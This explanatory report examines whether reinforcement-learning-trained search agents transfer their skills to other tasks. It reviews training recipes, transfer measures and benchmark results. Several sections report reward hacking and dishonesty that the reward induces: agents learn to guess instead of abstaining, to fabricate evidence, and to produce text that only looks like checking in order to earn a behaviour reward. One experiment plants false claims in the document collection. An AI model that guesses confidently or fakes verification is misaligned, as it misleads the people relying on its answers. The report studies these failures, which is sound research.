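# Do search agents trained by reinforcement learning get better at anything besides answering questions?

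## How search agents are trained and how transfer is measured

A search agent is a language model that answers questions by sending queries to a search tool, reading the results and deciding whether to search again. The idea grew out of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents once and gives them to the model to write an answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this design cannot correct a poor first query. Irrelevant documents can also lead the model to a wrong answer. Early search agents added more rounds of searching through hand-written prompts or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate recorded searches.

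Since early 2025 developers have mostly turned to reinforcement learning. The model makes its own attempts at a question, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The usual signal is an outcome reward, a number that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. *Search-R1* (2025), by Jin, Zeng and colleagues, describes the open recipe that many later papers start from. *ReSearch* (2025), published the same month, describes a similar one. Neither gives the model worked reasoning to imitate. *KnowGPO* (2026) calls outcome rewards the dominant way to train such agents, and *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (November 2026) still follows Search-R1's mix of questions.

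Search agents are rewarded for a narrow task, answering short factual questions with one tool. But the habits that help with it (working out which fact is missing, checking a result, trying again with a better query) would help in almost any job that involves tools. It is not obvious in advance whether training teaches those habits in a general form or only skill with one particular search engine.

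The answer has some practical importance because this training takes little compute and the methods are public. Jin and colleagues trained for 500 steps on one machine with eight H100 processors, and released their code and models. If such narrow training produced broadly capable agents, publishing the methods would spread more capability than their stated purpose suggests, and anyone who judged a release by its question-answering scores would underestimate it.

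### One question through the loop

Jin and colleagues print the full record, or trajectory, of a trained model answering the question "Curious is a women's fragrance by a singer born in what city and state?" This is a multi-hop question, which requires facts from several documents, each of which helps find the next. The model has to identify the singer before it can look up the singer's birthplace.

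Every question comes with the same short instructions. The model must first reason inside one pair of tags. If it lacks some knowledge, it may write a search query inside a second pair, and it gives its final answer inside a third. When the model finishes a query, the program that runs it, called the harness, pauses the model, sends the query to the search engine and pastes the top three passages into the text inside their own tags. The model then continues writing from there.

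The run went as follows:

1. The model reasoned that it needed to know who was behind the fragrance, and searched for "Curious fragrance information". The first passage named Britney Spears.
2. It searched for "Britney Spears birthplace". The passage gave McComb, Mississippi.
3. It searched for "McComb, Mississippi location" and got an encyclopedia article about the town.
4. It answered "McComb, Mississippi". This matched the reference answer exactly, so the reward was 1.

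Jin and colleagues interpret the third search as the model verifying its own conclusion, but it looks more like confusion, since the model's reasoning just before that search is that it still has to find out which city and state McComb, Mississippi is. The reward depends only on the last line, so it would be the same in either case. Search-R1 allows four actions, and the model used all of them on three searches and an answer, so one more search would have left it without an answer.

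A model given the same kind of training without a search tool guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston", which received a reward of 0. The bare answer "McComb" would also receive 0, because exact matching gives no partial credit.

### How the reward changes the model

Search-R1 works with two training algorithms. Its main results come from the older one, PPO, which trains a second model to predict rewards. Many later recipes use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. GRPO drops the second model and instead compares several attempts at the same question. Search-R1's GRPO runs use five attempts per question.

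Suppose the five attempts at the fragrance question turn out like this (the attempts are invented):

| Attempt | What the model did | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two searches, full answer | 1 | +1.22 |
| 2 | No search, guessed "Houston" | 0 | −0.82 |
| 3 | Found Spears, then guessed her birthplace wrongly | 0 | −0.82 |
| 4 | Three searches, full answer | 1 | +1.22 |
| 5 | Two good searches, answered only "McComb" | 0 | −0.82 |

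The advantage is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

The mean here is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so a success gets 0.6 ÷ 0.49 = 1.22 and a failure gets −0.4 ÷ 0.49 = −0.82. Every token (word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in an attempt gets that attempt's number. The update raises the probability of the tokens in attempts 1 and 4 and lowers the probability of those in the other three.

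The searches in attempt 5 were as good as those in attempt 1, yet the update discourages them exactly as much as the blind guess in attempt 2. It also fully encourages the needless third search in attempt 4. *KnowGPO* identifies this weakness, which arises because one binary reward at the end of a long trajectory does not show which searches helped. The method still works because, over thousands of questions, good queries turn up in successful attempts more often than in failed ones.

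The weights also depend on how hard the question is for the model. With one success in five attempts, the success gets +2.0 and each failure gets −0.5. With four successes, each success gets +0.5 and the failure gets −2.0. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the advantages vary with group size and with the convention for the standard deviation; the sample version would give +1.10 and −0.73 in the earlier example. If all five attempts succeed or all five fail, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to this part of the update. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. DAPO, a variant that Lin and colleagues describe, filters these groups out. Either way, the model learns from questions it can already answer some of the time.

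Search-R1's training objective limits how much each update changes the model. It gives no further credit for moving a token's probability more than 20% in the favored direction from its value when the model made the attempts. It also includes a small penalty for drifting from the starting model.

A search agent's trajectory includes retrieved passages that the model did not write. Without a correction, rewarding a successful attempt would also train the model to reproduce those passages. In Search-R1, Jin and colleagues therefore mask retrieved tokens out of the loss. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% across seven question sets with the mask and 34.3% without it. *GRASP* (2026) uses the same mask, which leaves only reasoning steps, tool calls and final answers in the loss.

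Even with masking, the documents affect training. The model chooses its next step based on the passages, so its behavior can adapt to the kind of passage it usually receives.

### What stays fixed during training

The same goes for everything else that stays constant over the 500 steps. The right-hand column below lists guesses about what a model could learn, and later evidence will support some of them better than others.

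| Fixed part | Setting in Search-R1 | What a model could learn that holds only there |
|---|---|---|
| Document collection | A 2018 copy of Wikipedia | Nearly every person or place has one tidy article |
| Search engine | E5, which matches texts by meaning; three passages per query | A name plus one word ("birthplace") brings up the right passage |
| Tool format | One tool, with the query between tags | The exact tags, and the assumption that search is the only possible action |
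| Turn limit | Four actions | Stop after two or three searches |
| Question style | Natural Questions and HotpotQA | Every question has a short answer that someone has written down |
| Reward | Exact match with a reference answer | Always answer, briefly, even when the evidence is missing |

Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* that filling gaps in the 2018 Wikipedia collection raised scores by more than the differences between training algorithms.

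Other recipes use different constants, though each model still trains under a single set. *Harness-1* (2026) allows 40 turns and gives a reward at the end that combines search quality, evidence for the answer and a penalty for extra turns. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) keeps the tag loop but scores answers by word overlap, so "McComb" alone would earn about two-thirds of the answer credit. It also adds a reward for correct format. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) treats the prompt template, the reward and the optimizer as separate choices that can each be studied.

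### From a new question to a new kind of task

Papers use the word "generalization" for different things. Jin and colleagues label two of their seven test sets in-domain and five out-of-domain. All seven use the same Wikipedia copy, search engine, tags and limit of four actions, so "out-of-domain" there means questions that other people wrote. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) complain in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* that much of the reported evidence for generalization from reinforcement learning comes from mild changes like this. They contrast moving from one shopping site to another with moving from shopping to mathematics. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish harder tasks in a familiar environment from environments where the background knowledge, observations and possible actions all differ.

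For search agents a finer scale is useful:

1. new questions from the training datasets
2. other question datasets, with everything else the same
3. a different search engine or document collection
4. a different tool format, more tools, or a different harness
5. long research on the open web, with whole pages to read and sometimes a report to write
6. shopping, household and game environments, where search is one action among several or absent
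7. business software, office work and coding, where success often means a correct end state and no question needs answering

The steps are ordered by how much of the training set-up they keep, not by expected difficulty. They also change several things at once, especially the later ones. For example, Xi and colleagues allow 5 turns in their search environment during training and 30 in their household environment, which also has a different set of actions and returns "Nothing happens." for every invalid one. If an agent does badly after moving between such environments, its score alone doesn't show which difference was responsible.

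The benchmarks that come up in later sections fall into these families:

- **Single-hop questions.** Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, where one retrieved fact is enough.
- **Multi-hop questions.** HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle, where the agent has to chain facts.
- **Web research.** BrowseComp asks for short answers that take persistent browsing to find. GAIA mixes browsing with files and other tools. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) consists of expert-level academic questions.
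- **Websites.** WebArena sets tasks on working replicas of sites such as shops and forums.
- **Shopping.** In WebShop the agent searches a simulated store and buys the product that fits a description.
- **Household and laboratory.** ALFWorld is a text-only home where the agent finds and handles objects. SciWorld moves similar tasks into a science laboratory, with more possible actions.
- **Games.** TextCraft is about crafting Minecraft items, BabyAI is a grid world with written instructions, and Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes without getting them stuck.
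- **Tool calling.** BFCL tests whether a model calls functions with the right names and arguments. τ-bench adds a simulated customer and company rules. The MCP benchmarks use tools that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software.
- **Office work and coding.** OfficeQA asks questions about a large archive of government financial documents, and APEX sets professional tasks from fields such as banking and law. SWE-bench asks for fixes to real software bugs, and Terminal-Bench for work at a command line.

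The name "SearchQA" means different things in different papers. Xi and colleagues use it for a single question-answering environment with a search engine, while *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* uses it for the seven single-hop and multi-hop sets together.

### Two measures of transfer

An environment used in training is held-in, and one that the model meets only in testing is held-out. The basic measure of transfer is the held-out change:

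held-out change = held-out score after training − held-out score before training

Xi and colleagues report this change averaged over the environments they did not train on, and *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) does the same for negotiation and other social tasks. The change can be negative, and an average can hide this because a gain of 10 points in one environment and a loss of 10 in another average to zero.

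A change in points is hard to interpret without knowing how much there was to gain. The second measure therefore compares it with what direct training achieves:

transfer ratio = held-out change ÷ gain of a model trained directly on the held-out task

With invented scores for a model trained only on search:

| Held-out task | Before training | After search training | After training on the task itself | Held-out change | Transfer ratio |
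|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 30 | 36 | 80 | +6 | 0.12 |
| Spreadsheets | 10 | 13 | 16 | +3 | 0.50 |
| Household | 25 | 20 | 90 | −5 | −0.08 |

Search training adds more points in shopping than in spreadsheet work, but in shopping the gain is only about an eighth of what direct training would give, compared with half in spreadsheets. Training on shopping is therefore the better way to improve a shopping agent. If the spreadsheet result holds up, it would be stronger evidence that the learned habits generalize.

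That last condition matters because the ratio becomes unstable when direct training gains little. If direct training had raised the spreadsheet score by only 1 point, the ratio would be 3, and mostly noise. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows this problem with a different index, which divides the relative gain on other tasks by the relative gain in mathematics, the training domain. Two of the paper's fine-tuned models have almost the same average on other reasoning tasks, 45.3% and 45.2%, but their index values are 68.6% and 741.5%. The second model had improved far less at mathematics, so the small denominator made its transfer look enormous. The ratio used here has a different denominator and measures something different, but a small denominator can distort it in the same way.

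Both measures also depend on the starting model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on identical mathematics data, and their performance on many other tasks moved in opposite directions, so a result from one model family is weak evidence about another.

### Why the score before training matters

Measuring transfer requires testing the same model before and after search training. For example, if a search-trained agent scores 45 in a shopping environment it has never seen, a score of 30 before training would mean that what it learned carried over, 45 would mean that training made no difference, and 52 would mean that training made it worse. Another company's model can't serve as the baseline, because it differs in many ways besides search training.

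The main comparison in Search-R1, for example, omits the untrained model in the same loop with the same four actions. The often-repeated 41% improvement is relative. The best 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 43.1%, which is 12.7 points above the 30.4% for retrieval-augmented generation with the same search engine and documents. That gap combines the effect of training with the effect of being allowed to search more than once. The two systems also used different versions of the model. The best agent started from the raw base model, while the retrieval baseline used the instruction-tuned one because base models failed to follow the instructions. These differences don't undermine the paper's claim to have built a better question-answering system, but they mean the 12.7 points don't measure the effect of training alone.

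When a model scores near zero before training, its score can rise or stay the same but can hardly fall. Liu and colleagues had this problem with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld. They first gave it a short round of reinforcement learning on WebShop and, for SciWorld, a round of supervised fine-tuning on expert demonstrations, so that later scores could move both ways. The fix was sensible, but it meant the model had already seen environments that later served as held-out tests.

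Even a proper before-and-after comparison can mislead if the two models write their answers differently. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each before and after reinforcement learning mostly on mathematics. Commonly used scoring programs look for the answer inside a special box, so they missed the right answers that models often gave in ordinary sentences before this training. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the apparent gain averaged 22.5 points, but it fell to 4.0 when Lyu rescored the same outputs with a program that accepts either form. Answer format accounted for 82% of the gain across comparisons with a clearly positive reported gain, and 75% across all comparisons with a non-zero gain. It accounted for almost none of the gain in a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with another recipe, so the same correction can't be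 applied to every result.

Wang and Heckel (2026) reach a related conclusion in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. They briefly trained base models and their fine-tuned versions on the test's format and style of question, without the correct answers, and most of the performance gap between the two disappeared on reasoning tasks.

Neither paper studied search agents, but a search agent could have the equivalent problem if it wrote tool calls in slightly wrong syntax. This would be a real failure, because the harness could not run the call and the task would not get done. Still, a clearer prompt or a more forgiving harness might recover the lost points without training. A gain on held-out tasks is evidence of better searching or checking only to the extent that the untrained model had the same prompt, tools, turn limit and scoring, and could already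 make valid calls.

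## What training changes in querying, checking and repeating searches

Agents can carry habits from search training to other tasks only if the training creates those habits. The best evidence comes from the controlled study by Zhao and colleagues, who trained agents on the same 9,000 multi-hop questions with four reward methods. They used the same code and eight attempts per question for each method, then tested the agents on 4,125 questions from five datasets. Unless noted otherwise, the figures below are for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with a limit of four search turns.

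The methods differ in how they credit individual searches:

- **Search-R1** here means an outcome reward alone, with GRPO.
- **GiGPO** also compares steps from different attempts that had reached a similar point.
- **IGPO** rewards each search by how much it raises the probability that the model gives to the right answer.
- **Tree-GRPO** starts new attempts from the middle of existing ones and compares the branches.

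The plain outcome reward had the highest average accuracy in three of the five combinations of model and tool format, so the more elaborate methods did not reliably help.

### Better answers without better queries

Zhao and colleagues tested how training changed the queries by running the trained agents on 2,000 fresh questions whose supporting documents were known. At each step, they gave the untrained model the same question and search history, asked it to write the next query, and compared the documents retrieved by its query with those retrieved by the trained agent's. Recall is the share of supporting documents found, and overlap is the share of retrieved documents that earlier steps had already returned. All figures except turns are percentages.

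| | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the trained agent | 64.0 | 63.5 | 66.1 | 59.5 |
| Search turns per question | 2.00 | 1.67 | 3.00 | 2.05 |
| Recall, trained | 37.2 | 49.6 | 43.1 | 39.8 |
| Recall, untrained | 41.7 | 40.0 | 43.6 | 42.6 |
| Overlap, trained | 4.2 | 10.5 | 40.2 | 26.5 |
| Overlap, untrained | 7.9 | 7.6 | 36.0 | 8.7 |

Only GiGPO produced an agent whose queries found more of the evidence than the untrained model's. The agent trained with the plain outcome reward had recall 4.5 points lower than the untrained model, but it retrieved fewer documents it had already seen, which is one part of trying again with a different query. The other three methods led agents to retrieve more documents they had already seen.

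In this comparison, the untrained model only continued searches that a trained agent had begun, so the table doesn't show when the untrained model would have stopped on its own or how many questions it would have answered correctly. Other experiments, including one described below, do show accuracy rising after outcome-reward training.

Accuracy can rise while recall per step stays flat. Suppose a question needs two documents. One agent finds the first document twice, while another finds the first and then the second. Both have a recall of 50% at each step, but only the second agent ends up with all the evidence. Accuracy may also rise because an agent reads the passages better, more often gives the short answer that exact matching accepts, or relies more on what it remembers. Only some of these changes would be useful in an office or a shop, and the accuracy score doesn't distinguish them.

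Agents can also retrieve more of the right documents without a clear gain in accuracy. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) planted a wrong answer in the conversation, then gave two search agents 20 results per query instead of five. Recall of the documents containing the answer rose by 8.6 points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points (95% interval −5.0 to 6.0).

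Zhao and colleagues attribute the different search patterns to the rewards. GiGPO gives more credit to steps near the end of an attempt, which favors short attempts, whereas IGPO can reward every search, which encourages more searching. The IGPO agent averaged 3.00 turns whether the test allowed 4, 8, 16 or 32. An average that close to a whole number suggests that the agent searched three times for almost every question, without judging whether it had enough evidence.

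A reward aimed at that decision may work better. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) describes training an agent to recognize when its evidence is insufficient. During training, distinct queries increased to more than six per question, and document recall also rose.

### How an outcome reward reinforces guessing

The 2018 Wikipedia collection, which most open recipes use, lacks 295,331 of the documents that the three training datasets cite as support. The agent therefore could not retrieve the intended evidence at all for 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions. The Search-R1 agent still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once in eight attempts. A question affects the model only if the attempts include both right and wrong answers, because otherwise every advantage is zero. The agent was right in all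 eight attempts on 831 questions and had mixed results on the other 866, which make up roughly 10% of the training set. The other methods had between 698 and 890 such mixed questions.

Here is how one of them could teach the wrong lesson (the attempts are invented):

1. The question depends on an article that the collection lacks. The model makes eight attempts, and none of the searches finds anything useful.
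2. Two attempts give the right name from memory or by luck. Five give a wrong name, and one reports that the documents do not contain the answer.
3. The two right answers receive a reward of 1 and the other six attempts receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58.
4. The update makes every token in the two successful attempts more likely, including the useless queries and the unsupported answer. It discourages the honest report exactly as much as the wrong names.

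This may not be true of all 866 questions, since another article may sometimes have contained the missing fact. But recall and guessing probably still explain much of the signal.

When Zhao and colleagues added the missing documents and retrained, scores on the completed collection were 2.1 points higher for Tree-GRPO and 5.8 points higher for Search-R1, with the other two methods in between. As a control, they removed the unanswerable questions and trained on both versions of the collection. The difference shrank to 0.2 to 1.0 points, so the missing evidence explains most of the gap.

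The control also shows that training on the unanswerable questions lowered scores. With the old collection and all 9,000 questions, the Search-R1 agent scored 43.7. With only the 5,679 answerable questions, it scored about 46, despite having over a third fewer to learn from. All four methods improved by at least 1.4 points when the unanswerable questions were removed. A gap that small could be noise for any one method, but that is less likely when all four improve.

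Completing the collection does not remove the incentive to guess. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, explain this with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model has probability p of being right, answering has an expected reward of

p − λ(1 − p)

which is better than abstaining when p > λ ÷ (1 + λ). With λ = 1 the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Exact matching sets λ to 0, so the threshold is zero and any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining.

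Yang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with the Search-R1 recipe and tested it on questions whose evidence they had deleted, using a prompt that allowed it to abstain. Abstention fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% within 100 training steps, depending on the run. But even at the start, the models they tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present, so training mostly removed a general willingness to abstain rather than an ability to recognize missing evidence.

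A related problem is reasoning that isn't based on the retrieved text. *SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used another language model to judge whether agents' reasoning depended on facts in their search results, and classified 16.0% of Search-R1's cases as fabricated evidence. This rate was measured after training, so it can't show how much of the problem training caused, but the reward does not penalize fabrication when the answer happens to be right.

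### Checking

In *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them*, Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025) measured checking more directly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model, on web research questions and used another language model to look for particular behaviors in its trajectories. The percentages below are the share of trajectories with each behavior, averaged over three web benchmarks.

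| Behavior | Before training | After outcome-reward training | After training that also rewarded the behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying information across sources | 28.3 | 25.2 | 67.3 |
| Weighing the authority of sources | 18.1 | 9.8 | 50.8 |
| Recovering from its own errors | 39.7 | 11.2 | 86.5 |

Outcome-reward training raised the agent's accuracy on WebWalkerQA, a test of finding information by navigating websites, from 15.3% to 26.1%, even though the agent visibly checked less.

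The fall in error recovery may partly reflect an improvement. The model learned to write correctly formatted actions within about 20 training steps, so it probably had fewer mistakes to recover from. That explanation doesn't apply to weighing authority, which fell by nearly half.

Rewarding the behaviors directly made them common but gave worse results than using the outcome reward alone. Jin, Paladugu and Xiong conclude that the model learned to produce text that looked like checking to get the extra reward. Checking does seem useful when a model learns it another way. When the researchers fine-tuned the same model on a stronger model's trajectories that showed these behaviors, and then trained it with only the outcome reward, it reached 37.2% on WebWalkerQA.

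Yang and colleagues tested checking more strictly by adding paraphrased copies of a false answer to the Wikipedia collection while leaving the original evidence in place. They counted how often agents switched to the false answer on questions the agents had previously answered correctly. Outcome-reward training reduced switching from 42% to 35% with one copy, but increased it from 59% to 68% with eight.

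The details suggest that training made the agent better at searching but less cautious. With eight copies of the false claim present, the trained agent reached the original evidence on 16% of questions, compared with 7% for the untrained model. But when it missed that evidence, it was more likely than the untrained model to accept the false claim. The released Search-R1 agent also searched less when copies were present, 1.89 times per question instead of 2.49. Copies of a true claim reduced its searching by about the same amount, so it stopped when it saw an answer, whether or not the answer was right.

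### The tool format and the search limit

Some apparent search skill depends on the format the model must use for tool calls. Zhao and colleagues compared Search-R1's tags, which they call XML-style, with the Hermes format, in which the model writes a structured object containing the tool's name and arguments. The instruction-tuned Qwen models had already learned Hermes before search training began.

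Models scored higher with Hermes than with tags in six of eight comparisons across two instruction-tuned models and four methods. With the outcome reward, for example, Qwen3-8B averaged 49.5% with Hermes and 42.4% with tags. The clearest exception was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with IGPO, which scored 33.8% with Hermes and 38.1% with tags. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had no instruction tuning, could not write Hermes calls reliably enough to be trained with them. With tags and the outcome reward, it reached 45.5%, higher than either instruction-tuned model with tags.

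The seven-point difference is larger than the drop caused by the missing documents, but syntax may not explain all of it. The Hermes agents had a somewhat more capable tool, which accepts several queries in one call and lets the model choose how many documents to request, while the tags hold a single query. One "turn" in their results can therefore contain several searches.

The limit on turns leaves its own mark. These are the results for the outcome reward with Qwen3-8B:

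| Turn limit in training | Accuracy with a test limit of 4 | Accuracy with a test limit of 32 | Turns used with a test limit of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 1.73 |
| 8 | 21.0 | 44.8 | 4.01 |
| 16 | 36.0 | 37.9 | 2.52 |
| 32 | 22.1 | 43.3 | 5.40 |

The agent trained with a four-turn limit made no use of 28 extra turns in testing. The agent trained with eight turns lost more than half its accuracy when the limit was cut to four, presumably because it often ran out of turns before answering. Across all four methods, raising the test limit above the training limit improved accuracy by at most about half a point.

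Training with a limit of 32 instead of four tripled the number of turns and lowered accuracy by six points. GiGPO and IGPO also scored four to five points lower with the larger limit, while Tree-GRPO hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues attribute the losses to unstable training on long attempts. They add that questions in these datasets rarely require more than eight searches, so there was little to gain from searching longer.

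### Longer searches

Results differ on harder questions. In *MCP-Universe RL*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on DeepDive, a set of 2,234 questions whose answers are spread over several web pages. The agent could search Google and read whole pages for up to 40 turns, and another language model judged whether its final answer was correct. Over training, the success rate rose from about 0.22 to about 0.52, with a peak of 0.65. The average response grew from under 3,000 tokens to around 40,000.

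Luo and colleagues used the same configuration for two other runs, each with its own tasks. In bug fixing, success rose from about 0.11 to 0.43 and responses grew from 13,000 to 33,000 tokens. In a set of simulated everyday applications, such as shopping and banking, success rose from about 0.48 to 0.55 and responses grew from 1,000 to over 5,000 tokens. All these figures come from the training tasks. Luo and colleagues wanted to show that their software could train agents in different domains, and did not test whether an agent trained in one domain improved in another.

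The contrast with the Wikipedia agents comes from how many pages an answer requires. When it requires many, attempts that read more pages succeed more often, so the outcome reward makes long attempts more likely. The same kind of reward can also lead agents to search less. In *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026), which studies agents trained with limited resources, a Tree-GRPO agent stopped searching entirely and a Search-R1 agent averaged half a search per question.

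Luo and colleagues interpret the longer responses as the agent learning to read more pages before answering, instead of answering from the first result as it had earlier. This is plausible, and reading more pages is useful in itself, but longer responses are weak evidence of better checking. The token count probably includes the text of the retrieved pages, so much of the growth may be text the agent read rather than wrote. The count also does not show whether the agent compared sources or just opened pages until one contained an answer.

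*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents can search more without searching better. It compares six agents, all using the same search engine and harness, on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed document collection and human labels for the relevant evidence. The best agent answered 74.1% of questions correctly with a median of 14 searches, while the worst answered 38.0% correctly with a median of 33. Across the six, accuracy was almost perfectly correlated with the share of evidence found (r = 0.99) and barely correlated with the amount of text in the agent's context (r = 0.16).

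Between 77% and 94% of searches, depending on the agent, added no new evidence. Wrong attempts were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as right ones. Long searches don't necessarily cause wrong answers, since an agent may keep searching because it can't find the evidence. Six agents are also too few to estimate the correlations precisely. A comparison within questions is more convincing. On the 366 questions where only some agents found a document containing the answer, those that found one were right 73.8% of the time and the others 2.2%.

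An agent can have the evidence and still fail to use it. When Pagadala and colleagues put the decisive passage directly into the context of one agent, Nemotron, the agent used up its search allowance and returned no answer in 19 of 51 attempts. Judged by length alone, those attempts would look like its most thorough. The DeepDive run would provide stronger evidence of checking if its records showed the agent dropping a wrong candidate answer after a later search contradicted it, and doing so more often as training went on.

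## Replacing the search engine or the document collection

The mildest change for a search agent keeps the tool's format and instructions and puts a different engine, or different documents, behind it. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, trained Qwen2.5 agents on the usual 2018 Wikipedia copy and then connected them to Google Search without further training. Their aim was to compare training questions. Besides two existing sets they used 20,000 new ones, which a language model wrote and revised using feedback from a search agent's attempts to answer them. These are the accuracies with Google, in percent:

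| Training questions | GAIA, 3B | GAIA, 7B | BrowseComp, 3B | BrowseComp, 7B | HLE, 3B | HLE, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions and HotpotQA | 12.5 | 14.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| MuSiQue | 13.5 | 15.6 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| New questions | 18.8 | 24.0 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 7.0 |

Xu and colleagues report relative gains on GAIA of 36% for the 3B model and 50% for the 7B model over the strongest alternative, though their scores work out to 39% and 54%. The absolute gains are 5.3 and 8.4 points, or about five and eight more correct answers out of roughly 100, so chance could explain a good part of them. On BrowseComp, the best agent answered only about five of 200 questions correctly.

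The agents could evidently work with a search engine they hadn't used before. But every agent in the table had search training, so the scores don't show whether that training helped with Google.

### The two-by-two test

A trained agent may do well with a new search engine because it has learned to search better with any engine, or because the new engine improves every agent's results. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to test both the trained and the untrained agent with both the old and the new engine.

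Suppose a trained agent's score rises from 50 to 60 when it switches to Google (the numbers are invented). If the untrained agent rises from 40 to 50, the trained agent keeps its ten-point lead. If the untrained agent rises from 40 to 60, the training gives no advantage with Google. The trained agent's scores are the same in both cases, so this kind of transfer should be measured by its lead over the untrained agent with the new engine, which is the held-out change.

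In *WebSeer*, He, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B with supervised fine-tuning on long trajectories and then with reinforcement learning. During training, the agent searched with Google, but only within Wikipedia. They then tested it on a local copy of Wikipedia from 2022 and on the open web. Neither condition matches training exactly, because the local copy changes the search engine and the open web mainly widens the collection. Accuracies are given in percent for four question sets that He and colleagues count as in-domain and three they count as out-of-domain.

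| | Local Wikipedia | Open web | Effect of moving to the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain, untrained | 72.4 | 77.2 | +4.8 |
| In-domain, trained | 78.9 | 82.6 | +3.7 |
| *Lead from training* | *+6.5* | *+5.4* | |
| Out-of-domain, untrained | 49.3 | 51.6 | +2.3 |
| Out-of-domain, trained | 59.1 | 57.7 | −1.4 |
| *Lead from training* | *+9.8* | *+6.1* | |

The trained agent kept a clear lead over the untrained model with both engines. Its lead on out-of-domain questions was smaller on the web, but one of the three out-of-domain sets has only 125 questions, so the difference may be noise. He and colleagues emphasize that their agent does even better on the open web than under restricted search. This improvement is weaker evidence than the lead, because the untrained model gained slightly more from the same switch on in-domain questions.

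Reinforcement learning probably accounts for only part of the lead. On HotpotQA with local retrieval, accuracy rose from 62.9% to 68.8% after supervised fine-tuning and to 70.9% after reinforcement learning.

A better search engine can also shrink the trained agent's lead by making search skill matter less. This seems to have happened on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The untrained model scored 65.4% and the trained agent 78.9%, apparently with local retrieval (the HotpotQA scores reported beside them match that condition). On the open web, they scored 85.7% and 90.0%, so the lead fell from 13.5 points to 4.3. That doesn't necessarily mean the trained agent searched any worse, because Google may have found most of the answers for both.

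Another comparison in the same paper omits the controls. On FanOutQA, FRAMES and SimpleQA, WebSeer averages 67.2% (the paper gives 65.3%, which doesn't match its three scores) and a 14-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent averages 26.2%. He and colleagues conclude that the Search-R1 agent performs poorly, but it searched a local copy of Wikipedia while WebSeer searched the open web. The untrained Qwen model averaged 61.3% on the open web, about 35 points above the Search-R1 agent. Most of the 41-point gap between the two agents therefore appears without any search training, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of the search source.

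### Searching for tools instead of documents

Two studies of tool selection address the same question. A model with thousands of available tools cannot read every description, so it has to search a catalog for the ones it needs. In *Beyond Single-Shot*, Fang and Glass (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter planner called ToolQP to do this search. ToolQP splits a request into sub-tasks, writes a query for each, reads the results and may try again. Its reward depends mainly on how highly the right tools rank in the combined results.

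Fang and Glass trained ToolQP with one retriever and tested it with five others. The scores below are average gains in nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the right tools are nearer the top of the first ten results.

| | Retriever used in training | Five other retrievers |
|---|---|---|
| Tool collections used in training | +10.6 | +5.6 |
| New tool collections | +7.1 | +5.4 |

With a different retriever, ToolQP kept about half of its gain on familiar collections and three quarters on new ones. The gain varied a lot between retrievers. On familiar collections the largest was 9.9 points, but with a retriever that other researchers had already fine-tuned for tool search, ToolQP lowered the score from 60.4 to 59.3. As with SimpleQA, there was less room for improvement when the search engine was already good.

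This is nearly a two-by-two test, but the "untrained" scores come from sending the user's request straight to the retriever without a planner, so the gains combine the benefits of planning and training. With the original retriever and new tool collections, a 30-billion-parameter model that was only prompted to plan gained 4.2 points. ToolQP gained 5.6 points after SFT, and reinforcement learning added another 1.5. Fang and Glass did not run the prompted planner with the other retrievers.

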